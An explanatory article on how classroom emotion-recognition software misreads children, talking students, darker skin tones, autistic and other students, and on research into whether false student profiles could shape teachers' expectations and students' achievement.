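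It is harder to tell how much the children's age matters. Averaged over the five models, accuracy is about 59% for both the CAFE children and the adults. But the adult pictures are internet photographs, which vary more in lighting and angle than the children's portraits, so the comparison may hide a weakness with children. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of age. People don't find these faces easy either, since untrained adults choose the intended label for about 66% of the CAFE pictures. All five models make the same mistake, and a little retraining removes much of it, which is better evidence of a problem with children.

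### Why a talking child can look surprised

The models labelled 69% of closed-mouth faces in CAFE correctly, but only 46% of open-mouth faces. Part of this gap arises because the two sets of pictures show different mixes of emotions. When the researchers compared only the six expressions that appear in both sets, the gap shrank, but it was still between 10 and 21 points for every model.

When the models misread open-mouth faces, 65% of their wrong answers were "surprise". Depending on the model, they mislabelled 22% to 51% of open-mouth faces as "surprise", compared with 6% to 14% of closed-mouth faces. On average, the models labelled 56% of the children's fearful faces "surprise" and only 38% "fear".

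The errors became more common as the jaw dropped further (action unit 26). In the third of pictures with the smallest jaw drop, 7% of the models' answers were "surprise". This rose to 21% in the middle third and 51% in the top third. Software, rather than trained human coders, measured the jaw drops, but two programs gave almost the same correlation.

Suppose a system samples 60 frames while a child reads aloud, and the child's mouth is open in half of them. At the rates above, the system would wrongly label about 8 to 20 of the 60 frames "surprise". This estimate is rough because the rates come from held expressions, and a mouth may open less during speech. But it suggests that students who answer questions, read aloud or discuss work with a partner could be mislabeled more often than students who sit in silence.

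Hallmen and colleagues also tested the models on videos of children reacting spontaneously. In one collection, the five models scored between 30% and 42%, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 34.2% of the clips. The researchers note that talking changes a child's face more than the expression does. Picking the frame with the most facial movement didn't help, because that frame often showed the child speaking or moving their head. They recommend models that follow a face over time.

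General AI models also rely on the mouth. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) sorted 3,500 AffectNet pictures by whether teeth were visible. GPT-4o's average recall across seven emotions was 56% when teeth showed and 45% when they didn't. For a model built to read facial expressions, recall fell from 46% to 39%. So a student who smiles with closed lips to hide braces may be harder to classify, although the study didn't test this.

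### Light, camera angle and skin tone in real lessons

Portraits don't show how a classroom affects the scores. Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues studied this in *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?*, using video of 69 students aged 11 to 18. The Vanderbilt University study appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of CVF's *Computer Vision × Education* workshop. Twenty-five students played a learning game in small groups, 24 worked in pairs at a laptop, and 20 did an "embodied" activity, moving around in front of four cameras.

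The researchers tested EmoNet, HSEmotion and a commercial product called iMotions, all of which rate valence and arousal. They compared pairs of frames that differed in only one factor, so they could attribute a change in the score to that factor. People checked 7,430 of these pairs.

Sadashiva and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the usual spread of the scores. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large. Averaged over the three models, the effect was 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle, 0.92 for skin tone and 0.76 for resolution. These figures don't show how often a student's label would change, because that also depends on a product's cut-offs.

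Lighting and camera angle often depend on where a student sits. A student who always sits beside a bright window or at the edge of the camera's view could get distorted scores in every lesson. The scores were less stable in the embodied activity than in front of a laptop, so lessons where students move around may produce more errors.

The researchers also grouped the students by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The table shows the average error in valence, which models usually score from −1 to 1. The errors in arousal follow the same pattern.

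| Fitzpatrick type | EmoNet | HSEmotion | iMotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.240 |
| II | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.255 |
| III | 0.198 | 0.229 | 0.268 |
| IV | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.281 |
| V | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| VI | 0.230 | 0.262 | 0.312 |

In every model, the error rises with each darker skin type and is 24% to 30% higher for type VI than for type I. But the choice of software matters just as much. EmoNet's error for the darkest-skinned students (0.230) is slightly lower than iMotions' error for the lightest-skinned ones (0.240). A school could reduce errors for everyone by switching products and still have a gap between groups.

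An average error also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. The software might rate darker-skinned students as unhappier than they are, which could make a teacher worry needlessly, or as happier than they are, which could lead a teacher to overlook a student who needs help. It might also make larger mistakes in both directions.

With 69 students and six skin types, there are fewer than 12 students per type on average. The researchers analysed about 55,000 frames, but many of them show the same students. The pattern fits the group's earlier work. Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025) found in *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* that the same four factors affected scores in three learning environments, and Ashwin and Biswas (2024) reported that students with darker skin were misclassified more often. All three studies come from the same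 university and share authors, so they don't confirm each other independently.

### Why the studies disagree about skin tone

Hallmen and colleagues found almost no difference between Black and White children, with average accuracies of 60% and 61%. South Asian children had the lowest accuracy, at 53%. The researchers concluded that skin tone doesn't explain the errors.

Both studies used EmoNet, and EmotiEffLib belongs to the same family as HSEmotion, so different software is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. The studies differed in almost everything else.

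| | Hallmen and colleagues | Sadashiva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Portraits | Video frames from learning activities |
| Ages | 2 to 8 | 11 to 18 |
| How they grouped students | Race labels supplied with the pictures | Fitzpatrick skin types |
| What counts as an error | The wrong emotion category | Distance from a reference score |
| Smallest groups | 10 South Asian children | Under 12 students per type on average |

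Neither study has an ideal measure of skin tone. Race labels are a crude substitute, since a South Asian child can have darker skin than a Black classmate. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, according to *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), and *TrustSkin* (2025) describes it as biased towards lighter skin.

*TrustSkin* also notes that lighting and cameras affect how people label skin tone. If raters tend to assign darker skin types to students in a dim corner of a classroom, some of the error that appears to come from skin tone will really come from the lighting.

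Both findings could also be correct. A portrait photographer can light every face well, but in a dim classroom a camera may lose more detail from dark faces than from pale ones. Skin tone would then make a real difference in lessons even though it makes little difference in portraits. Neither study directly tested skin tone and lighting together.

The type of score may matter too. Suppose poor light lowers a smiling student's valence score from 0.4 to 0.2. The Vanderbilt method would count an error of 0.2, but a program that only chooses a category might still label the student "happy". Hallmen and colleagues found that valence scores are fragile in general. EmoNet's agreement with reference scores (CCC) was 0.68 on adult pictures similar to its training pictures, but 0.21 on a different collection of adults and 0.22 on videos of children.

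The South Asian result is the least certain. It comes from ten children with about eight pictures each, so the 8-point gap amounts to six or seven extra mistakes in roughly 80 pictures. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers also compared children by mouth position, gaze, gender and age, and making many comparisons raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. They call the finding exploratory and suspect that the training data contained too few South Asian faces, but they haven't tested this. The result justifies studying more South Asian children, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a system would misread them.

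*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported in 2018 that commercial face software for guessing a person's gender made errors at different rates depending on the person's skin type and gender. Later audits tested emotion recognition software for bias by gender, race and age, mostly on adults.

### What retraining repaired, and where it failed

Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each model, which chooses the label, on a mixture of adults' and children's pictures. They then tested the models on children whose pictures they had not been trained on.

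Accuracy rose by 21 to 27 points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 points on another collection, NIMH, while accuracy on adults fell by no more than 1.5 points. In EmotiEffLib, accuracy on open-mouth faces rose from 49% to 85%, and the share wrongly labelled "surprise" fell from 38% to 7%. The models' features had therefore contained enough information to tell these expressions apart, but the final layer's boundary for "surprise" was in the wrong place. Pictures of 10 to 25 children were enough to produce most of the improvement.

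Retraining helped much less on collections left out of the training. When the researchers retrained the models on three collections of children's faces and tested them on the fourth, accuracy rose by an average of 5 points in one model and 4 in another, barely changed in a third, and fell in the remaining two. LibreFace's accuracy fell by 18 points on the NIMH collection.

After retraining, the best models matched the intended label for about 87% of the CAFE test pictures, compared with 66% for untrained adults. The gains largely disappear outside this collection, so the models have probably learned how its children pose and how its makers label them. Their higher score is not evidence that they understand children better than adults do.

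A school would therefore need labelled pictures of its own pupils, taken with its own cameras. About 190 pictures of 25 children might be enough for the basic emotions, which children can pose on request. But posed boredom is a poor substitute for real boredom, so labels for the states teachers care about would have to come from students' reports or observers' judgements, which often disagree.

Sadashiva and colleagues also halved the average gap between the lightest and darkest skin types, from 0.06 to 0.03. They did this by training the models further on altered versions of the pictures, so that the models would cope with more conditions. EngageAI's *Addressing Biases in AI Emotion Recognition for Education Equity* (2024) describes other methods, which give the model demographic information during training or reduce its reliance on that information. Developers who use these methods first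 have to collect or guess students' demographic details.

Reducing an error gap between groups during development doesn't guarantee a smaller gap for new students. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used face images and smartwatch readings from 57 students to develop software that estimates attention. During training, they penalised the software for differences in average error by gender or age. The gaps shrank on the validation data, which developers use to adjust a model, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other students.

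The same study shows how hard it can be to test for fairness. Software guessed the students' gender, age and ethnicity from the video. It classified about 95% of them as white, so the researchers had to leave race out of the analysis.

Training on more pictures of children doesn't automatically fix group differences either. *Emotion Classification of Children Expressions* (2024) describes earlier research in which training on children's faces improved the results, but differences between ethnic groups remained.

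### Gender, and gaps that start in the labels

Hallmen and colleagues found no gender gap in their pictures of children. But a gap can also start in the labels used to train the software. In *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) found that the online workers who labelled DAiSEE most often rated the men's engagement "high" and the women's "very high".

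The women may really have been more engaged, or the workers may have judged the same behaviour more generously in women. Nobody asked these students how engaged they were, and Thiering and colleagues point out that the labels may not allow anyone to tell which explanation is true. They retrained a model so that its ratings of men and women had nearly the same distribution, and they argue that an ideal system would always do this. But if the women were more engaged, forcing the ratings to match would create errors.

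Detectors that don't use a camera can also misread some students more often than others. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that use only records of what middle school students did in a maths program, such as their errors and requests for hints. The researchers measured performance with AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a moment of confusion than to a moment without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

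The confusion detector scored 0.72 for the 13 boys and 0.62 for the 21 girls. It scored 0.55 for the 18 students from one West African country and 0.66 for students who gave another race or nationality. The groups were small, and the researchers treat the differences as signals to investigate, not as proof of bias. Observers supplied the labels, and they may have recognised confusion less well in some groups.

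Nasiar and colleagues asked students to describe themselves in their own words, which revealed differences that an ordinary audit would miss. The boredom detector scored 0.56 for students who described themselves positively as learners, such as "good at math", and 0.72 for those who didn't. Perhaps bored students who see themselves as good at maths keep working, so the records show few signs of their boredom.

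### Autistic students

Critics often expect emotion AI to misread autistic students. For this to happen, the students' expressions must differ from those the software was trained on, and that difference must cause extra mistakes. There is more evidence that the expressions differ than that the difference causes extra mistakes.

In *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, software measured the smiles of 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic children and adults as they watched funny videos. The autistic participants smiled slightly less on average, but while 89 of them smiled less than the non-autistic participants, the other 35 smiled more intensely. A system that corrected every autistic student's score in the same direction would make the scores of the smaller group less accurate.

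Other research is also mixed. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, a systematic review, includes a study in which autistic children aged 9 to 12 made expressions that were accurate but more unusual than other children's. In another, autistic children aged 9 to 16 smiled less in conversation, and so did the strangers talking to them. The number of smiles a camera records may therefore depend partly on the other person. *Digitally assisted diagnostics of autism spectrum disorder* describes the findings on autistic people's expressions as inconsistent and dependent on how researchers measure them.

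Software can usually find an autistic person's face. In the study *Towards the automatic detection of social biomarkers in autism spectrum disorder*, the toolkit OpenFace successfully analysed 99% of video frames for both autistic and non-autistic participants. Any extra errors for autistic people are more likely to arise when a system interprets their facial movements.

There is some direct evidence of such errors. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports that ready-made emotion models performed inconsistently on neurodiverse groups. Its combination of two models, adjusted for autistic children, matched experts' labels about 90% of the time while the children interacted with a robot. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) warns that tools for detecting adults' facial movements may not suit autistic children, whose muscles may move differently.

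But the experts may have misread the children. To judge the risk, a school would need error rates for autistic and non-autistic students in the same lessons, checked against what the students themselves reported. Published figures of this kind are hard to find.

### ADHD, facial differences and speech impairments

Direct tests of face and voice emotion AI on students with ADHD are also hard to find. The concern comes mainly from how the systems work. Many students with ADHD fidget or look away while they listen, so a rule that treats an averted gaze as distraction would count against them. Basic emotion labels are also slightly less accurate when a child looks away from the camera, by 6 points for the models Hallmen and colleagues tested on the NIMH pictures.

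Similar reasoning applies to students with facial differences. A student with facial paralysis may be unable to raise one corner of the mouth, and a system that relies on this movement could miss their smile. Scars, a cleft lip or a drooping eyelid could also change the features that a model uses. These are predictions based on the software's design, not measured error rates, but a developer could test them fairly easily with volunteers.

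In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on everyday sounds made by minimally speaking children and adults with neurodevelopmental conditions. The models had to choose among six labels, such as "delighted", "frustrated" and "request". The best model reached an F1 score of only 0.45 out of 1, even after training on this kind of recording. The score shows that these sounds are hard to classify, but it doesn't measure whether minimally speaking students are misread more often than other students, because the recordings include adults and the task has no matching test on other speakers.

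A stammer or a speech sound disorder could lead emotion AI to misread a student. It can change the rhythm and loudness of speech, which the system may treat as signs of arousal, and it can cause errors in the transcript. The size of the effect in a classroom is unknown.

### Cultural rules about showing emotion

Families and societies teach children different rules about which feelings to show and to whom. One child may have learned to hide annoyance from a teacher, and another to show it openly. A model trained mainly on data from children who follow one set of rules could easily misjudge those who follow another.

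The webcam experiment by Cowen and colleagues supports this concern only indirectly. Individual faces followed the average reaction less closely in its small Japanese sample than in the United States, but this finding concerns people's expressions, not the errors of classroom software.

Race labels can't settle whether students from some cultural backgrounds are misread more often, because they don't record how a child grew up. Two children may both be labelled South Asian although one was born in Leicester and the other arrived from Dhaka last month. A proper test would have to compare students from different cultural backgrounds in the same room and ask them what they felt. Without their answers, a low score for visible enthusiasm could mean either that a student was bored or that the student had learned to be reserved in front of adults.

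### Which voices are harder to classify

Most speech emotion research studies adults, and accuracy varies greatly from one adult to another. *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers* (Mitra, Romana and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each speaker instead of averaging over all the recordings. The best model had an average recall above 75% for only about 5% of the speakers in a large podcast collection and about 12% of those in a smaller collection made at Apple.

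In the Apple collection, the model passed this threshold for 14% of the men but only 7% of the women. The collection has 85 speakers in total, so the gap may depend on a handful of people. A model can score well overall and still perform poorly for most individuals, whatever their gender.

Children's voices add further difficulty. Feng and colleagues adapted six models to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral state in children's speech. The F1 scores varied widely depending on the model, from 0.53 to 0.89. A model based on Whisper-Large, a speech recognition system, scored lowest, although it had done best at judging whether children's speech was intelligible. Software that is good at making out a child's words may therefore be poor at judging the child's mood.

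Feng and colleagues also note that speech recognition designed for adults performs substantially worse with children. Words are often a better guide than tone of voice to whether a feeling is pleasant, so transcription errors could make this harder to judge in children. The same problem could affect students whose accents the speech recogniser handles badly. This is a reasonable inference, but few studies have directly measured how students' accents affect emotion AI.

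At least one small study has tested emotion AI on second-language speech. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danish adults aged 55 or over to say "It is time to get ready" in Danish and English while sounding happy, sad, angry or calm. Software placed each recording on a chart of valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far that position was from a target for the intended emotion.

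The study found no significant difference between the age groups or languages, but with 12 people in each group, a statistical test would reliably detect only a very large difference. The listed tests also compare the two age groups within each language rather than the languages with each other.

The system also wasn't very accurate for anyone. In the pilot study, the targets for happy, sad and angry were all 0.5 from the neutral centre of the chart. If the final study used the same targets, a program that placed every recording at the centre would have been off by 0.5 each time. The teenagers' average error was 0.50 for anger in English and 0.57 for happiness in Danish, no better than that program's. It was lower for sadness, at 0.40 in English and 0.29 in Danish. The system's inaccuracy for both groups may partly explain the lack of a gap between them.

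One teenager told the researchers that the software labeled them sad when they tried to sound happy, and sad or calm when they raised their voice to sound angry. These participants knew which emotion they were supposed to convey and could see the system's output. Students in an ordinary lesson often have neither an assigned emotion nor access to the output, so a mistake may go unnoticed even if the system makes it every day with the same student's voice.

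## Can a wrong profile change how teachers treat a student?

One wrong label does little harm if the software deletes it when the lesson ends. But a school can store the labels and combine them into a student profile, which next year's teacher may read before meeting the student. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the effects of giving teachers false information about students. The students often change a little, and sometimes not at all. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with emotion AI, so the closest evidence about software comes from systems that predict which students will drop out.

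### Why more data doesn't fix a wrong profile

It seems reasonable to hope that mistakes about single moments will cancel out over a term. Some of them will. Each score has three parts:

score = true state + offset + noise

Averaging many of a student's scores reduces the noise, which changes from one reading to the next because the student blinks or a shadow crosses the desk. It doesn't reduce the offset, an error that stays the same for that student. The offset might come from eyebrows that sit low at rest, a seat beside a bright window or a skin tone that the software handles badly.

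Suppose Leila's true level of confusion averages 0.40 over a term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software adds an offset of 0.10 to each reading, along with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error, which measures how far noise is likely to push an average, is 0.30 divided by the square root of the number of independent readings. With 100 readings, the standard error falls to 0.03, but the offset is still 0.10.

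| Readings | Standard error | Typical profile, with 95% range | Does the range include the true 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 (0.21 to 0.79) | Yes |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.62) | Yes |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.56) | No |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.50 (0.48 to 0.52) | No |

After four readings, the range contains the right answer but is too wide for anyone to put much trust in it. After 100 readings, it has narrowed around a wrong answer. The teacher would have more reason to trust the profile as the term went on, even though its error had not changed.

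Hanwang's camera takes a picture every second, so it collects 900 readings in 15 minutes. The noise in these readings is correlated, because a shadow on Leila's face at 10:42:01 will probably still be there at 10:42:02. If the correlation between any two readings' noise is 0.1, the standard error for 100 readings is 0.30 × √[(1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100], or about 0.10. Software that assumed the readings were independent would report 0.03.

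Turning scores into labels doesn't remove the offset either. Suppose Leila's true level stays at 0.40, the noise follows a bell curve, and the dashboard shows "confused" for any score above 0.5. The software would flag her in about 37% of checks without the offset and 50% with it. A classmate who was just as confused, but whose face the software read without the offset, would look noticeably less confused in the end-of-term report.

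Comparing Leila only with herself would help. If the software subtracts her October average from her November average, a fixed offset cancels out, so the method is useful for spotting change. But it can't rank her against other students, and it fails if the offset changes. If Leila moved from a window seat to one by the wall, her profile could show a change of mood even though her mood had stayed the same. To measure the offset itself, the school would need independent evidence of how confused she was, most obviously her own account.

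### What a self-fulfilling prophecy requires

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that changes behaviour in ways that make it come true. For a student profile, five things have to happen:

1. The software gives the student a false label.
2. A teacher believes it.
3. The teacher treats the student differently.
4. The student changes as a result.
5. New data seem to confirm the label.

A profile can also seem to come true in other ways. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007), a short encyclopedia entry, distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecy from bias and accuracy. Suppose Leila's profile describes her as giving up easily. If she already did so before the profile was written, the teacher's expectation is accurate. If she doesn't, but the teacher sees an unfinished answer and assumes she gave up when she had run out of time, the teacher's judgement is biased and Leila herself is unchanged.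 The expectation becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it leads the teacher to change her behaviour, for example by giving her easier problems, so that she gets less practice and starts abandoning the hard ones.

In each case, the teacher may conclude that the profile was right. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to know whether the original belief was false and whether the student later changed. Experimenters can arrange for the belief to be false by making it up themselves.

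### The Pygmalion experiment and its critics

The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1965 at an American elementary school. Rosenthal and Jacobson, who describe it in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), told teachers that a new test had identified children who were about to have a spurt in intellectual growth. The test was actually an ordinary IQ test, which the children took again later. The researchers had selected about a fifth of the school at random, so any difference between the selected children and the rest should have come from the teachers' beliefs or from chance.

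The table shows the gains in IQ points after a year.

| Grade | Other children | "Spurters" | Difference | Number of "spurters" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 27.4 | +15.4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 16.5 | +9.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 5.6 | +3.4 | 12 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 17.4 | about 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 10.0 | −0.7 | 11 |
| All | 8.4 | 12.2 | +3.8 | 65 |

A difference of 3.8 points across the school would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. But most of the difference came from 19 children in the two youngest grades, and the other 46 showed little or no effect.

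Some of the scores were also very strange. Jussim lists five "spurters" with extreme gains, including one whose IQ rose from 17 to 110 and another whose IQ rose from 133 to 202. Without these five, the difference between the groups disappears. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) describes two further objections by the psychologist Robert Thorndike: very young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try, and the teachers gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they expected to do well.

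Later experiments partly addressed the worry about coaching. Raudenbush found that when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, labelled pupils still did better in studies where the tester didn't know which pupils were labelled. However, one experiment deliberately varied whether testers knew, and it found an effect only when they did. Raudenbush gives that experiment extra weight because of this design.

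Rosenthal and Jacobson reported that a repeat of their experiment, at two schools in a small Midwestern town, produced different results. Teachers' expectations made no difference to total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, boys whom teachers expected to bloom gained over 16 points, while other boys gained less than nine. Girls who were expected to bloom gained just over five points, while other girls gained about 15. At the original school, the reasoning benefit had been among the girls. Rosenthal and Jacobson had no explanation for the difference and concluded that their first results were "not universal".

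According to Jussim, only about a third of attempts to demonstrate a self-fulfilling prophecy over the next ten years succeeded. Critics took this as failure, while supporters pointed out that only about one in 20 would succeed by chance. Both were partly right. When Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies in 1978, they found an average correlation of about 0.30 between expectations and outcomes, and the results were too consistent to be due to chance. The evidence that expectations raise IQ remains much weaker than the evidence that they affect how people behave and what students learn.

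Another reason for caution in applying Pygmalion to emotion AI is that the experimenters told teachers something good about the children, while a wrong profile of boredom or confusion would often lower teachers' expectations. There is much less experimental evidence about false labels that lower expectations, because deliberately telling a teacher that a six-year-old will do badly would be hard to justify.

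### When teachers believe a label

A false label can't affect teaching if the teacher doesn't believe it. Raudenbush combined 18 experiments that, like Pygmalion, gave teachers flattering information about randomly chosen pupils and measured the pupils' IQ, though one experiment compared two existing groups. The effect averaged only 0.11 standard deviations, but it depended strongly on how long the teachers had already known the pupils.

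| Weeks the teacher had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Labelled pupils who would outscore the average unlabelled pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 63% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 53% |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | 49% |

If the information had no effect, the last column would show 50%. The false information therefore worked fairly well on teachers who had just met their pupils and not at all on those who had taught them for more than two weeks. In one experiment that gave teachers the information late in the school year, 61% of them said afterwards that they hadn't expected the children to improve because of it. Some said they knew the children and what to expect of them.

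How well teachers already knew their students may not explain the whole pattern. Experimenters who reached teachers early also tended to deceive them more thoroughly. One falsified past grades and earlier teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores, and in another study the principal met each teacher to stress the importance of the scores.

Still, this is the best support for the argument that teachers will ignore or correct a wrong label. If software builds a profile of Leila between September and March, her maths teacher will have known her for six months by the time the profile looks solid, and will have good reason to trust that experience over a chart. But a profile carried over from last year or from another school reaches a teacher who doesn't know the student yet. Lecturers with 300 students may still hardly know them by the end of the year.

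The grades in which the effects appeared fit this explanation. Among experiments in which teachers had little prior contact with their students, Raudenbush found an average effect of 0.31 in grades 1 and 2, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7, when many American children start junior high school. Raudenbush suggests that children in the middle grades are less affected because their new teachers already know them by reputation. Jussim gives more weight to the possibility that children are more open to influence when they enter an unfamiliar place.

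The reply is less convincing for feelings than for ability. A teacher can soon see from homework and tests that a supposedly weak student can do the work, but has less evidence to correct a mistake about feelings. Even the trained judges in the AutoTutor study often disagreed with students about what the students had felt. A teacher who reads that a quiet boy is "often bored" may have no way to check.

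How authoritative the source seems also matters. Jussim reports that diagnostic labels such as ADHD or learning disability often strongly shape teachers' expectations, "presumably because they come with greater scientific credibility". A large minority of students with such labels don't have the condition, and many teachers lack the training to help those who do. Jussim thinks these labels often cause negative self-fulfilling prophecies. A figure such as "94.08% focused", the kind Hanwang's system produced, might carry similar authority, though finding out would take an experiment. Teachers might equally doubt its value, like the Beijing principal who called that system "not very useful".

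Experiments show that cues much weaker than a diagnosis can change how educators judge students whose work is identical. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) cites one in which Dutch teachers graded the same essays under different names. When the name suggested that the student belonged to an ethnic minority, teachers expected the student to enter a lower school track. In another, American school counsellors read identical transcripts and rated Black girls the least prepared for an advanced course.

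Teachers seem to rely on stereotypes much less with real students, whom they know better. According to Jussim, most studies in ordinary classrooms find that a student's background has little or no influence on teachers' expectations once researchers account for actual achievement. The main exception is that teachers routinely assume girls try harder than boys, although there is little evidence that they do. Effort is close to what engagement software is supposed to measure, and the online workers who labelled DAiSEE also gave women higher ratings. A teacher's opinion of a student's effort may therefore be a poor check on the software, because both could contain the same bias.

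### What teachers do differently

Teachers' expectations affect what teachers do more reliably than what students achieve. An early review that Raudenbush cites found an effect on how teachers and pupils interacted in 11 of 14 studies, on achievement in six of 12, and on IQ in none of nine. This pattern is consistent with an effect that weakens at each step, since a teacher can treat a student differently without changing how much the student learns.

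Rosenthal proposed four ways teachers favour students they expect more from. Teachers are warmer towards these students, give them more feedback on their work, teach them more or harder material, and give them more chances to respond and succeed. Hill and Jones report that a later review linked all four to both expectations and achievement, with the strongest results for warmth and the material taught. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* adds that teachers who expect little from a student may shift their time and effort to others.

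Some differences in treatment appear when teachers form expectations on their own. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* (Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms and examined teachers' feedback in 19 of them. According to Hill and Jones's summary, students whose teachers expected too much of them received more feedback about their performance. But the researchers couldn't confirm that the feedback explained the link between teachers' expectations and students' achievement.

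A label's effect also depends on what the teacher thinks the student needs. Raudenbush mentions a 1968 study of children with intellectual disabilities in an institution. The children whom the researchers had described as promising lost ground in IQ, apparently because the counsellors spent more time with those who seemed needier. A false "confused" label could likewise get Leila an extra explanation, which she might find tedious but which would probably not make her learn less. The greater risk is that a teacher takes a label such as "disengaged" as a description of her character or ability and gives her easier work or less attention.

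### How large the effects are, and how much is accuracy

Researchers who study ordinary classrooms record what teachers already expect early in the year, rather than planting false beliefs. They then test whether those expectations predict achievement at the end of the year, after accounting for students' earlier grades, background and motivation. Jussim estimates that a student whose teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher typically ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations ahead of a similar student.

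If a wrong profile lowered a teacher's opinion of an average student by half a standard deviation, then on these figures the student's achievement would fall by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations, from the 50th percentile to between the 46th and 48th. Most parents would object to that loss, though it is far too small to ruin a child's education.

Teachers' expectations predict students' later achievement mostly because the expectations are accurate. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the link, and self-fulfilling prophecy for the rest. Suppose a school noticed that students with gloomy profiles later got poor results. Neither the school nor the company that sold the software could tell from this alone whether the profiles had been accurate or had harmed the students, since either would produce the same pattern.

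Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed decades of research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* and reached similar conclusions. They also say it is unclear whether self-fulfilling prophecies do more harm than good overall. In a passage that the education blog Learning and the Brain quotes, they describe the effects as "typically small" and say that the effects don't build up much over time or from one teacher to the next.

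Hill and Jones used more recent data from North Carolina, where teachers rated every student's mastery of maths and reading on a four-level scale just after the state tests and before the scores came out. Some teachers consistently gave higher ratings than their students' results justified. Hill and Jones measured each teacher's optimism using data from other years, so that the current class couldn't influence it, and then followed students as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. A one-level increase in a teacher's expectation raised a student's score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up about three percentiles.

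The tests were multiple choice and teachers didn't mark them, so generous grading can't explain the gain. As a further check, Hill and Jones confirmed that the optimism of a student's future teachers had no effect on current scores. The gain generally didn't last into later years, except when students had the same teacher twice. For those students, high expectations in the first year had an even larger effect in the second.

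The method captures the effect of having an optimistic teacher, who may treat the whole class better. A false profile singles out one student, so its effect could be larger or smaller. The data also cover 2007 to 2013, before any school was likely to show its teachers an emotion score.

Averages this small can include a few large effects. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reviews research on teachers who differ in how readily they believe stereotypical information about students. The most biased teachers had large negative effects on their students. The review found only three researchers who had studied these differences in depth, so the evidence is narrow, but it agrees with Jussim's point that self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger among rigid or dogmatic teachers. Some of the largest recorded effects are among African-American students, students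 from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. If software also misreads some of these students more often, they could receive more false labels and be affected more by each one.

The quality of the research is uneven. According to Learning and the Brain, a review by Wang and colleagues found that 40% of the studies on expectations and achievement did not account for how well the students were doing at the start. Such studies can easily make an accurate expectation look like a self-fulfilling one, because a teacher who expects a struggling student to do badly will usually be right.

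### What happened when schools used risk labels

Published experiments that randomly show teachers true or false emotion scores are hard to find. No published study appears to have followed an emotion AI label through all five steps, from the software's mistake to a change in the student and new data that seem to confirm it. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from early-warning systems, which estimate each student's risk of dropping out. Like emotion AI, these systems give teachers a machine-generated label, but they base it on records such as attendance and test results, which are firmer evidence than a facial expression.

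*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that over half of US public schools had an early-warning system by 2015. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, the student's chance of graduating from high school on time.

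Wisconsin's dropout early warning system did more to show uncertainty than most emotion dashboards do. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that each score had a margin of error. Students were rated "high risk" only if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, and "low risk" only if their score minus the margin was above it. All other students were rated "moderate".

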